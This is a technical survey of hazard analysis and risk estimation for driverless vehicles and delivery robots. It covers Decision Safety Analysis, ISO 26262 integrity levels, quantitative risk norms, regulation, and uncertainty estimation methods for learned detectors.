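Carmakers and regulators also use the methods together. For the US road safety agency, Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, analysed ordinary car brakes with antilock, traction and stability control. They found nine hazards using HAZOP and STPA, then used FMEA and STPA to find the causes, which led to 198 safety requirements. The German car industry association, VDA (2025), covers all three methods in its guide to risk analysis. Combining methods is sensible on the evidence from the collision-avoidance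 system, where a team that used either method alone would have missed at least a quarter of the 30 hazards.

### Decision Safety Analysis

In 2022 Osborne and colleagues proposed a method that starts with the choices a machine can make. They had considered several other methods, including STPA and HAZOP-UML, a form of HAZOP for diagrams of robot software. They found HAZOP-UML exhaustive but unfocused, because a team has to apply every guide word at every point in the diagrams, even where a wrong choice would only waste time.

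Decision Safety Analysis also uses a diagram, a flowchart of one task. The flowchart marks understanding points, where the system needs a piece of information, and decision points, where it has to choose. For the shuttle, "Is a cyclist coming?" is an understanding point and "Enter or wait?" is a decision point. The analysis then has five steps.

The analyst first picks out the relevant environment variables, the features of the surroundings that should affect the decision. At the roundabout, these include a cyclist to the right and the state of the road. A pedestrian on the footpath 20 metres behind the shuttle is not relevant, because the shuttle would make the same decision without her.

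The next step is to identify the decision points and the options at each. The system can change only its own speed and direction, so it has few options. The shuttle can enter at various speeds or stop and wait.

In the third step, the analyst combines each option with the real state of the world and with the system's belief, meaning what its model of the environment contains. If the only variable is whether a cyclist is present, two real states, two beliefs and two options make eight combinations. Each further yes-or-no variable multiplies the number by four, because it can be true or false in both the world and the model. With *n* variables and *k* options, there are *k* × 4ⁿ combinations. If the analyst also considers whether the road is wet and whether a car is close behind, the number rises from eight to 128.

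The fourth step is to work out what would happen in each combination. The analyst writes the dangerous combinations in a fixed form that gives the task, the surroundings and the decision. For example, the shuttle is approaching a roundabout, there is a cyclist to its right, and the shuttle enters. A needless stop can also count as dangerous.

In the fifth step, the analyst looks for mitigations, which can apply to the sensors, the detection software, the decision software or the surrounding infrastructure. To find the causes that these have to address, the analyst does a HAZOP only at the points in the flowchart that could contribute to a dangerous outcome.

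The fourth step covers the cyclist in the left-hand lane, under "cyclist there, cyclist in the model, shuttle enters". The analyst can mark the outcome as a collision without knowing why the shuttle would enter. The team looks for the cause, a false prediction, in the HAZOP that follows, so they can still miss it after finding the dangerous decision.

### The blind corner

Osborne and colleagues worked through the method on their delivery robots. In their published example, a robot is approaching a blind corner with a stationary object in its path. It has four options. Combining them with the real state and the robot's model gives 16 cases, of which the paper prints 14:

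| Option | Corner exists and is in the model | Corner exists but is not in the model | No corner, but one is in the model | No corner, and none in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at current speed | Hazardous: collision | Hazardous | Safe, but only through a software bug | Correct |
| Continue at reduced speed | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Hazardous, perhaps less severe | Safe, but only through a software bug | Safe, but only through a software bug |
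| Take another route at current speed | Correct | Safe, but based on a wrong picture | Safe, but only through a software bug | Not printed |
| Stop and wait | Safe but inefficient | Safe but inefficient | Potentially unsafe: sudden stop | Not printed |

In the first column, the robot has a correct model but can still cause harm. Slowing down may make a collision less severe but does not make the corner safe, so Osborne and colleagues also require suitable route planning and a warning on approach.

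None of these measures works for the cases in the second column, because a robot cannot slow down for a corner that is missing from its model. The building management system, which also controls the doors and the lift, therefore has to enforce a lower speed near blind corners. It can do this only for permanent corners, so a separate requirement is for the robot to detect temporary ones, such as the corner behind a bag.

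The third column shows what can happen when the robot's model contains a corner that does not exist. (The paper calls this a false negative, but the usual term is false positive.) Carrying on, slowing down and taking another route all end safely, but stopping might not, because somebody walking close behind the robot would see no reason for it to stop and could fall over it. Because the analyst has to judge each option in each state, the method reveals this hazard, which a designer who assumed stopping was always safe would miss.

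The resulting requirement is that the robot "shall not falsely detect the presence of blind corners". No detector can meet this requirement perfectly, and it conflicts with the requirement to detect temporary corners. If engineers make the robot quicker to treat a short view as a blind corner, it will miss fewer real corners but stop more often for imaginary ones. They have to decide how many errors of each kind are acceptable. Osborne and colleagues leave such figures to later work, including the distance at which a robot must detect an object, which depends on the robot's size, speed and brakes.

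The ratings in the table are also open to question. A stop for an imaginary corner counts as potentially unsafe, but a stop at a real corner missing from the robot's model does not, even though the robot has no more reason to stop there and could stop just as suddenly. A bigger problem is that a single true-or-false value covers both the corner and the object behind it, so the table has no column for a robot that has the corner in its model but not the object, which is the usual situation at a blind corner. Using separate variables would fix this but increase the number of cases from 16 to 64.

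### The test against a full HAZOP

For the whole delivery system, Decision Safety Analysis and the targeted HAZOP produced 32 safety requirements, 3 for the building management system and 29 for the robots. To check whether the targeted analysis had missed anything, Osborne and colleagues carried out a full HAZOP at every point in the same flowcharts. It had 834 lines, took a great deal of time, and added no requirements for the robots.

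This is good evidence that the shortcut saved work without losing anything that a full HAZOP would have found. It is weaker evidence that the 32 requirements are complete. The researchers who invented the method carried out both analyses, using the same flowcharts and description of the building. A feature missing from that description would be missing from both sets of results.

The study also covers only one robot system, in a building whose owners can control much of what happens there. The building management system can slow the robots near a corner, but an ordinary roundabout has nothing similar to slow the shuttle. Osborne and colleagues don't claim that their results would hold elsewhere. In 2022 they were planning to try the method outdoors, with several robots at once, and on robots that work alongside people. They also wanted to extend it to sequences of decisions, which matters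 for the shuttle because after entering the roundabout it may have to decide whether to brake.

### What the description of the domain leaves out

All these methods depend on a description of the operational domain. Suppose the description for the shuttle lists cars, buses, lorries and bicycles but not horses. The Highway Code lets horse riders keep to the left-hand lane on a roundabout too, and a horse may bolt if a vehicle pulls out in front of it.

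If horses are not on the list of road users, none of these methods would prompt an analyst to consider one, though an analyst who rides might think of it anyway. An FMEA analyst would record that the detection software can miss a road user, but would judge the effect by the road users on the list. A HAZOP team would apply "no" to "detect road users" and think of bicycles. An STPA analyst would look for situations in which accelerating is unsafe, and would have no reason to consider a horse that is too close but not in the way. Decision Safety Analysis would have no variable for the horse, so the analyst would have no combination involving it to judge.

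Osborne and colleagues say that the analysis could miss critical interactions if the description lacks a key element, and they leave checking the description to other research. STPA's definition of a hazard refers to a worst-case environment, but analysts can only choose the worst of the environments they have thought of. Berger therefore has analysts list the operating conditions before they list any losses. In her example, designers consider 30 kilometres per hour a safe speed for a driverless vehicle in an area closed to people. Bad weather then makes the road slippery, the braking distance grows, and the vehicle crashes even though no part has failed. If the description includes slippery roads, analysts can check whether that speed is safe on them before the vehicle is in use.

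A fuller description makes the analysis longer, so analysts have to leave some things out. Berger suggests limiting a study to certain weather, reducing the number of vehicles and pedestrians, or analysing maintenance and restarts separately. These limits are reasonable if the team records them and someone later analyses what they exclude.

The description must also match the place where the system will operate. The driverless car company Waymo (2020) wrote that safety analysis must address the system's particular operational domain. It described expanding to new places in stages, first with people driving, then with the software driving and a trained operator on board, and finally without a driver. The early stages give engineers a chance to find unexpected local hazards while a person can still brake for them.

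## Scoring hazards and deciding how much risk is acceptable

A hazard analysis can list dozens of ways a machine could hurt someone, and a team cannot give them all the same attention. Engineers therefore score each hazard to decide how much work it needs. Someone also has to decide how much risk may remain when the machine goes into use. The scoring scheme carmakers normally use assumes that a driver can step in, so it does not fit a driverless car.

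### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for electrical and electronic malfunctions, scores each malfunction together with the situation in which it happens. Losing the brakes in a car park and losing them on a motorway are separate entries. Each entry gets three ratings, which Shastry (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment in Autonomous Vehicles*, sets out as follows:

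| Rating | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Almost inconceivable | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
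| 4 | – | High probability | – |

The three ratings together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 7 is level A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. A lower total, or a zero for any rating, gives "QM" (quality management), which means the carmaker's ordinary development process is enough. The higher the level, the more rigorously engineers have to design and check whatever prevents the malfunction.

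Exposure measures how often the vehicle is in the situation, and none of the ratings measures how often the part fails. The standard matches the required level of care to how bad a malfunction would be, so at this stage nobody has to estimate how likely the software is to fail.

Companies rarely publish their hazard ratings. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) is an exception. It rates hazards for a truck that follows road crews along the hard shoulder of German motorways to shield them from traffic. The truck is unmanned and drives at up to 12 km/h. In one entry, the truck is parked on a slope when its software wrongly switches to manual mode. It starts to roll, drifts into the right-hand lane, and a car hits it.

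Severity is 3 because the car is travelling much faster than the truck. Exposure is 4 because almost every job involves slopes and passing traffic. Controllability is 1 because the truck drifts sideways at only about 0.4 metres per second, so approaching drivers can easily notice it and brake or steer away. The total is 8, or level B. The team also rated the same fault with a convoy of lorries in the lane, where the second lorry touches the truck because the lorry in front hid it from view. The injuries would be less serious (severity 2), but the driver has less chance to react (controllability 2), so the level is again B.

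A design change can move a high rating to a part that is easier to build well. At first, the goal of keeping the truck on the hard shoulder had level D, which applied to its sensors, decision software and steering. The team then added a limiter on the steering angle, so that a steering error would take the truck into the traffic lane more slowly and give other drivers longer to react. The original goal then dropped to level B, and level D applied to the limiter instead. A device that stops the wheels from turning too far is probably much easier to develop to that level than software that recognises lane markings.

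The ratings are the weak point because they rely heavily on expert judgement. Stolte and colleagues checked a few of the exposure ratings against data, but the severity and controllability ratings are entirely expert judgement. In another entry, the truck fails to stop for a broken-down car with somebody standing between the two vehicles. The experts rated this S2, E2 and C1, a total of 5. They chose C1 because a person can step aside from such a slow vehicle, but somebody changing a wheel with their back to the truck might not. A rating of C3 would raise the total to 7, and the hazard would need level A instead of QM.

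### Delivery vans in a depot

*Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) applied the scheme to vans that drive themselves between the washing, charging and loading stations of a parcel depot. Sensors around the site track vehicles and people, and a central computer sends each van its path ten times a second. The vans also have their own short-range obstacle detection, which triggers emergency braking.

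The analysis found eight hazards, such as lost brakes or a wrong prediction by the central computer, and all eight end with a van hitting a pedestrian. Pandey and colleagues turned them into six safety goals and rated each goal in three scenarios:

| Safety goal | Below 10 mph, access restricted | 10–25 mph, access restricted | 10–25 mph, pedestrians anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van detects obstacles independently | QM | QM | B |
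| Brakes still work after a single fault | QM | QM | B |
| Speed and acceleration stay within limits | A | A | C |
| System monitors the radio link | QM | QM | A |
| Depot sensors detect obstacles | QM | A | C |
| Emergency stop is always available | QM | A | C |

They recommend starting with slow vans in areas closed to pedestrians, where an operator needs only modest safety engineering, and adding the other scenarios later. The advice is sensible as long as the restrictions hold. If a gate broke, the depot would move from the second column of ratings to the third.

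The ratings are hard to check because the paper gives the final levels without the severity, exposure and controllability behind them. Two of the B ratings look too low. Pandey and colleagues explain that emergency braking makes these hazards partly controllable, but one goal covers the loss of the van's obstacle detection, which triggers emergency braking, and the other covers the loss of the brakes, which emergency braking also needs. If emergency braking were not counted, both goals would rise to at least C. The existing C ratings may be too high for this depot, because they are based on an impact at 25 mph and the paper gives the site's top speed as 15.

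One of the requirements also contains an arithmetic error. A van must stop if it loses contact with the central computer for more than three seconds. This limit is based on the van travelling 10 metres, the range of its sensors, in three seconds at 15 mph, but it would actually travel about 20 metres. The limit would have to be 1.5 seconds, and less once the braking distance is included.

### When no driver can react

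Controllability covers what the people involved, mainly the driver in an ordinary car, can do to avoid harm. In a driverless car, everyone on board is a passenger. Other road users can still react, as in the ratings for the motorway truck, but Stolte and colleagues expect driverless vehicles that carry passengers to have very low controllability.

One answer is to rate every hazard C3. Shastry objects that this makes vehicles needlessly expensive, because the high levels apply to many more parts. It also does not account for how well the vehicle itself responds to a fault, so a car that can pull over safely gets the same level as one that stops in the fast lane.

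Shastry's Virginia Tech thesis proposes replacing controllability with a Risk Mitigation Factor, which depends on how quickly the vehicle must reach a safe state after it detects a fault. The factor ranges from M0, for faults that leave the most time and add little risk, to M3, for faults that leave the least time and add a great deal of risk. Combined with severity and exposure, it gives an Autonomous Vehicle Integrity Level in place of the ASIL.

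The engineer next lists the vehicle's possible reactions, such as switching to a second processor, and checks that they are fast enough and reduce the risk enough. In the thesis's example, a fault has severity 4 and a 0.9 probability of causing harm, so the risk is 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. A reaction that cuts the probability to a fifth leaves a risk of 0.72. If that is still above the designer's limit, the engineer adds another reaction and checks again.

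This method takes the vehicle's own abilities into account, but the designer has to supply most of the numbers. Shastry suggests that switching to a second processor could cut the probability of harm to a tenth, but switching achieves nothing if both processors run the same faulty program. The method also starts from a detected fault, so it does not help when the shuttle wrongly predicts that a cyclist will leave the roundabout, because there is no fault to detect. In its comparison, the thesis makes the old scheme look stricter than it is, because it gives level D to an engine hazard rated S3, E3 and C3 when its own table gives C.

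### A budget for injuries

Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, argue that exposure is also hard to rate, because a driverless vehicle influences which situations it gets into. They give the example of a fault that limits a car's braking to 4 metres per second squared. A human driver who expects full braking may discover the fault too late. An automated car that knows about the fault can slow down and leave a larger gap. If its designers have also programmed it to avoid braking harder than 3 metres per second squared, for comfort, it will rarely need more than 4. Engineers therefore cannot rate the exposure until they have designed the driving software, although the rating is supposed to guide that design. The number of situations to rate is also practically unlimited.

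The researchers, several of whom worked for companies developing automated vehicles, propose to start from the harm instead. A risk norm sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, such as light injuries or deaths. It can also cover events that hurt nobody, such as frightening a pedestrian by passing too close. Engineers then divide all possible incidents into types and give each type a share of the allowed frequency. For every consequence class *j*, the shares have to satisfy

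Σₖ f(j, k) < F(j)

where f(j, k) is how often incidents of type *k* lead to consequence *j*, and F(j) is the limit for that consequence.

The following budget covers 100 million hours of driving by a shuttle fleet. Its numbers illustrate the method and do not come from accident data.

| Incident type | Incidents allowed | Light injury | Severe injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a pedestrian or cyclist below 10 km/h | 200 | 140 (70%) | 60 (30%) | 0 |
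| Hits a pedestrian or cyclist at 10–70 km/h | 50 | 10 (20%) | 30 (60%) | 10 (20%) |
| Collides with another vehicle | 300 | 180 (60%) | 15 (5%) | 3 (1%) |
| Total | | 330 | 105 | 13 |
| Limit | | 400 | 100 | 15 |

The remaining 34% of collisions with vehicles injure nobody. The plan meets the limits for light injuries and deaths but exceeds the limit for severe injuries by five. The designers could lower the number of slow collisions allowed with pedestrians and cyclists from 200 to 180, or the number of faster ones from 50 to 40. Either change brings severe injuries down to 99. The second also prevents two deaths, but it may be harder to achieve. If they choose it, the safety goal is for the shuttles to hit a pedestrian or cyclist at 10–70 km/h fewer than 40 times in 100 million hours.

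This goal applies whatever the cause, whether a worn brake, a software error or a camera that fails in low sun. Engineers can therefore write a complete set of goals without a complete list of hazards, provided that every conceivable incident belongs to one of the types. The three types above would not cover a collision with a kangaroo, but adding "hits an animal" would, even if nobody had thought of kangaroos.

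A complete set of goals does not show that the shuttle meets them. To show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit of 40, using driving data alone, the fleet would need to drive about 7.5 million hours without such a collision. In practice, engineers have to base much of their case on estimates for individual components and situations, and an unknown hazard can still make their conclusion wrong.

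Numerical limits correct a weakness in ISO 26262. Under the standard, thousands of software components can contribute to a single goal with level A, and each inherits level A however many there are. If every component adds a little risk, the total may be much higher than intended. A frequency limit for the goal has to be divided among all the components.

The total does not show who gets hurt. Warg and colleagues write that meeting a limit on deaths would hardly be acceptable if everyone killed were a child, even if children are harder to avoid. Engineers could prevent this with a separate limit for children, but only if the vehicle can tell children from adults. They also acknowledge that some people will object to a document that in effect permits a certain number of deaths per hour of operation.

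### Whether a design flaw has a probability

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, and her colleagues have a more basic objection to numbers, which is that flaws in software and system design have no meaningful failure probability. Engineers can estimate how often brake hoses burst by testing a thousand of them, but software does not wear out. The software that shut down the Mars Polar Lander's engines too early would have done so again whenever it received the same signals, so there was no failure rate to measure.

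Gregorian and Yoo (2021), in *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, add that new systems have no historical data from which to estimate a probability. They cite the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries, for which Boeing predicted one failure in 10 million flight hours, but two caught fire within the first 52,000. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two or more failures in that time would have been about one in 74,000, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation.

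In interviews with 23 people who work on risk in the US defence sector, some described risk assessment as a formality carried out to satisfy a superior. Organisations defined terms such as "low probability" differently, so two partners on one project could give the same risk different priorities. A risk matrix combines estimates of severity and probability in a grid, with one on each axis and a level of risk in each cell.

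Gregorian and Yoo keep the grid but replace probability with a score for the measures against each hazard. A measure that reduces the hazard through design gets 3 points, one that detects the problem and responds gets 2, and training or procedures get 1. The analyst adds the points, counting each kind of measure only once, so the maximum is 6. Hazards that the designers have eliminated go in a separate category.

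For the delivery robot at a blind corner, a permanent speed limit near mapped corners would earn 3 points. Detecting temporary corners and slowing down would earn 2, and telling staff not to leave bags in the corridor would earn 1. The total is 6, the best score possible without eliminating the hazard.

The score directs designers' attention to what they can change, and it gives more points for a safer design than for a warning notice. But it doesn't account for how well each measure works, even though the thesis stresses that the quality of the measures matters more than their number. A detector that misses half of all temporary corners earns the same 2 points as one that misses one in a thousand.

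To satisfy the US military's safety standard, Gregorian and Yoo convert the score into a probability category, with 0 becoming "frequent" and 6 becoming "improbable", although they would prefer to use the score by itself. The robot's collisions would thus count as improbable even though no one has measured how often they happen.

The main reply to Leveson's side is that nobody can release a system without making some estimate of its risk. Suppose a company puts 1,000 shuttles on the road, each driving 3,000 hours a year, and its managers expect no deaths in the first year. They are assuming a rate well below one death in 3 million hours, whether or not they write it down. Warg and colleagues similarly say that the integrity levels in current standards already contain implicit limits on accidents. If a written estimate turns out to be wrong, as Boeing's did, engineers also know to look for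 the reason.

Both sides have a point, because they are partly talking about different quantities. A flaw has no failure rate of its own, but the situations that trigger it occur with some frequency. If the shuttle's software always predicts that cyclists in the left-hand lane will turn off, it is wrong whenever one continues round, and an observer can count how often that happens. This works only for a flaw that engineers know about and have not yet fixed, and only while traffic stays the same. For unknown flaws, engineers can still check the fleet's record against a frequency limit, but a low estimate made before release deserves much less trust.

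### How companies and regulators set the limit

Warg and colleagues leave the limits in their norm unspecified and expect society and customers to have a say in them. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of research and regulation, concludes that some risk will always remain in automated driving. It calls for regulation to define an acceptable level with public involvement and to consider more than the death rate.

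*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's approval process as an assessment of the residual risk of each new deployment. The decision is a judgement based on twelve criteria, which combine measurements with qualitative evidence because no single measure is enough (Waymo, 2025). The criteria cover whether the system meets its requirements, performs well where it will operate, and has measures against known risks and monitoring to catch new ones. Waymo also says the industry has no consensus on how a company should show that it is ready.

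BMW's *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains the framework behind the company's first system that lets a driver look away from the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper warns that its examples sacrifice some realism, particularly in their numbers, so readers can learn how BMW reasons about risk but cannot take the limits from them.

Regulators mostly compare the machine with a person, such as the competent human driver in the United Nations rules of June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which contains proposed wording for the official guidance, describes this driver as a general concept for comparison. Manufacturers must explain how they define and apply the concept, including any national differences, but the guidance does not recommend one method over another. A manufacturer could, for example,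 compare crash rates or model how quickly an attentive driver would brake.

Letting companies choose the comparison they use to judge safety suits a technology that is still changing, but two companies could choose different comparisons and both declare their cars safe enough. Much therefore depends on the authority that reviews the safety case.

The comparison with human drivers must also cover the same kinds of roads the automated system uses. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) examined two earlier sets of rules, UN Regulation 157 and an EU regulation of 2022. Both use human driving as the baseline, but only the EU regulation ties the criteria to the system's operational domain. Suppose people have one crash per million kilometres on motorways and three on average across all roads. An automated system that drives only on motorways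 and has two crashes per million kilometres has a lower crash rate than the overall human average, but twice the rate of human drivers on motorways. According to the review, it is also unclear how to apply the criteria to anything beyond accident statistics.

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a voluntary code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships, which took effect on 1 July. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* requires human oversight and aims for the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. It defines intolerable risk as "a level of risk that would neither be negligible nor tolerable", which does not help a shipowner decide whether a particular risk is tolerable.

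Governments will have several years to see how the code works in practice. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO plans to gather experience with the voluntary version first. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

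## Estimating how often a learned component fails

A limit on accidents is only useful if engineers can estimate whether a machine will stay within it. This is hardest for learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. For example, engineers cannot work out the error rate of the driverless shuttle's cyclist-detection software by reading its code, so they have to measure it.

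### Confidence scores and calibration

A detector gives each object it reports a confidence score between 0 and 1. This score can differ widely from the probability that the object is there, so a score of 0.9 for a cyclist may not mean a 90% chance of a cyclist. Training raises the scores of correct answers in the training images, and a large network can fit those images almost perfectly. Its scores may then be too high for new images.

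A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. About 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 should be correct, to take the example in *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026). Suppose engineers check 1,000 of the shuttle's detections by hand:

| Score | Detections | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 375 | 75% | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 165 | 55% | 0.05 |
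| 0.3 | 200 | 80 | 40% | 0.10 |

The high scores are too high and the low ones too low. A common summary, the expected calibration error, is the average of the gaps, weighted by each group's share of the detections. Here it is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.11, where zero would mean perfect calibration.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration was getting worse even as networks made fewer mistakes. It found that the simplest remedy, and often the most effective, is temperature scaling. Engineers divide the network's raw outputs by a single number, the temperature, before converting them into scores. They choose the temperature that best fits a set of labelled images. When there are only two possible answers, a temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 0.75. Similarly,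 0.6 becomes 0.55 and 0.3 becomes 0.40, so all three scores in the table would now be right, though real data rarely fit so neatly. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that the correction does not change the network's accuracy.

The correction can stop working under distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a component and the data it receives in use. Recalibrating the component normally requires labelled images from the new conditions, which engineers may not have. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The largest fall in average precision, which reflects both false and missed detections, was 63% and occurred at night. Detectors from the widely used YOLO family had the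 best-calibrated scores. The bad-weather images came from a different collection, so differences in cameras and streets may explain part of the fall.

Calibration also doesn't account for missed objects, the error that matters most at the roundabout. A cyclist the software misses gets no confidence score, so a perfectly calibrated detector could still miss half of all cyclists. Engineers therefore also measure recall, the share of real objects that the software detects.

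### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper is a second, simpler program that runs alongside a learned component. It estimates the chance of an error from the circumstances, such as rain or darkness, instead of relying on the component's own score. Michael Kläs and colleagues at a Fraunhofer software engineering institute in Germany developed the idea. Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, attributes uncertainty to three sources:

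- *Model fit:* the component has not learned the task well enough, perhaps because its training images contained few cargo bikes.
- *Data quality:* the input is poor, for instance because there is rain on the lens.
- *Scope compliance:* someone is using the component outside the conditions it was built for.

To build a wrapper for the shuttle, engineers first choose factors that the vehicle can measure while driving. They then fit a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that sorts test images into groups with different error rates. One group might be images taken in rain, after dark, with the object more than 20 metres away. The engineers count the errors in each group on a separate set of labelled images and calculate an upper limit for the group's true error rate. While the shuttle drives, the wrapper finds the group that matches the current image and outputs that group's limit.

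*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) calls an estimate dependable if it is a justified upper limit at a stated confidence level. Suppose the software makes four errors on a group of 200 images. The observed error rate is 2%, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 4.5%. A group of 20 images with no errors has an upper limit of 14%, because 20 images are too few to rule out a fairly high error rate.

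A separate model estimates the chance that the shuttle is outside its scope. A cautious way to combine this estimate with the limit on the failure rate within the scope is to count every answer outside the scope as wrong. If the limit is 4.5% and the chance of being outside the scope is 2%, the probability that the answer is right is at least 0.955 × 0.98, or 93.6%, which leaves an uncertainty of 6.4%.

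In 2021 Jöckel and Kläs compared wrappers with deep ensembles, which are sets of separately trained networks whose disagreement is treated as a sign of uncertainty. They tested both methods under practical difficulties, such as limited training data, and concluded that wrappers were especially beneficial in those conditions. Kläs had helped invent wrappers, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applies a wrapper to flow cytometry, a laboratory technique that measures cells one by one as they pass through a laser beam. Knowing how uncertain a result is helps users decide whether to rely on it.

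A decision tree has sharp boundaries, so the estimate can jump when the rain gets only slightly heavier. Smoothing the boundaries would reduce these jumps, but it would not account for causes of error that the wrapper does not measure. If all the rainy night images come from well-lit streets, the 4.5% limit does not apply on an unlit road. The wrapper will still report that limit there unless lighting is one of its factors or part of its scope check.

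### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction deals with uncertainty by giving a set of possible answers instead of one. Engineers choose how often the set may leave out the correct answer, say 10% of the time, and use labelled calibration cases to decide how large the sets must be.

For each calibration case *i*, they calculate sᵢ, which is 1 minus the score that the software gave to the correct answer. A large value means the software did badly. They sort the values and pick the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the allowed error rate. If that value is q, the set for a new image contains every answer *y* that satisfies

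1 − score(y) ≤ q

With 99 calibration cases and an α of 10%, q is the 90th smallest value. If q is 0.7, the set contains every answer with a score of at least 0.3. Suppose the software scores a shape at the roundabout as 0.50 for a cyclist, 0.35 for a motorcyclist and 0.15 for a pedestrian. The set is then "cyclist or motorcyclist", and the shuttle should enter only if it would be safe in both cases.

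The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new case in with the calibration cases would not change any of the probabilities. Under this assumption, the new case's value is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the scores are badly calibrated, although poor scores make the sets larger.

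A set of labels does not help with a cyclist whom the software never detects. An extension called conformal risk control can limit the share of missed objects instead. It does so by adjusting the threshold τ, the lowest score at which the vehicle treats a detection as real. In the version that Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, use, engineers pick the highest threshold for which

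n/(n + 1) × R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here R(τ) is the average share of objects missed in the *n* calibration images. The second term accounts for the new image by assuming the software misses every object in it. For a limit of 20%, the share missed in calibration can be up to 19.6% with 199 images, but only 15.8% with 19.

Taylor and colleagues applied this to a ready-made YOLO detector without retraining it. On photographs of traffic in fog, rain, snow and sand, they set a separate threshold for each kind of weather. The detector then missed between 18.8% and 19.4% of objects in held-out test images, within the limit of 20%. With a single threshold for all weather, it missed 25.1% in fog. On BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 labelled driving images, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night when the threshold was set on clear daytime images, because night images are not exchangeable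 with those.

Separate thresholds for the night images brought the misses back within the limit, but the detector then produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A shuttle that braked for all of them would hardly move. This can happen because the formula limits misses but not false alarms. Taylor and colleagues therefore propose that engineers choose a number λ, the number of false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. Let p be the probability that a detection is real. Keeping the detection risks a false alarm, with an expected loss of 1 − p, and discarding it risks a miss, with an expected loss of λp. Keeping it is better when p is at least 1/(1 + λ), so with a λ of 9 the vehicle should react to anything with at least a 10% chance of being real. The rule needs a calibrated p, which a separate model estimates from the detector's outputs. The rule does not by itself limit the share of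 misses, and Taylor and colleagues plan to add such a limit later.

Sorting images by weather makes the guarantee more relevant, but the vehicle has to identify the weather, and the camera-based weather software in the experiment could not reliably detect fog. Conditions also persist, so a shuttle that enters a fog bank will take thousands of similar images in a row, which is very different from drawing images at random from a calibration set. The 20% is also an average over images, so a detector could stay within it by finding everything in four images out of five and nothing in the fifth.

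### CUBICS: an estimate for each situation

In *CUBICS* (August 2026), Herd, Kelly and Trapp proposed keeping a separate failure estimate for each situation and updating it as a machine gains experience. Some of that experience can come from shadow mode, in which the component runs in a real vehicle but does not affect its driving, so engineers can record its mistakes without anyone getting hurt.

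A situation is a combination of conditions, such as fog at dawn. Rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night give eight situations. CUBICS assumes that the chance of failure is roughly constant within each one, and counts the successes, *r*, and the failures, *s*. It converts the counts using subjective logic, an extension of probability theory that gives missing evidence a number of its own:

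- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The three numbers add up to 1. The expected success rate is the belief plus *a* times the uncertainty, where *a* is the success rate engineers assume before they have any evidence. If *a* is a half, this gives the same estimate as Laplace's rule. The method is a form of Bayesian updating, so each new observation moves the estimate less as the evidence grows.

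Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates approached the true rates and stayed less certain for the rarer situations. The researchers then tested a YOLO detector on the 10,000 validation images in BDD100K and treated every labelled person as one trial:

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
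|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

For fog at dawn or dusk, the belief is 5/24 and the uncertainty is 2/24, so the expected recall is 5/24 + ½ × 2/24, or 0.25. This low recall barely affects the pooled figure because only 22 of the 24,650 people were in that situation. Even if the detector had missed all 22, the pooled recall would still have rounded to 0.653.

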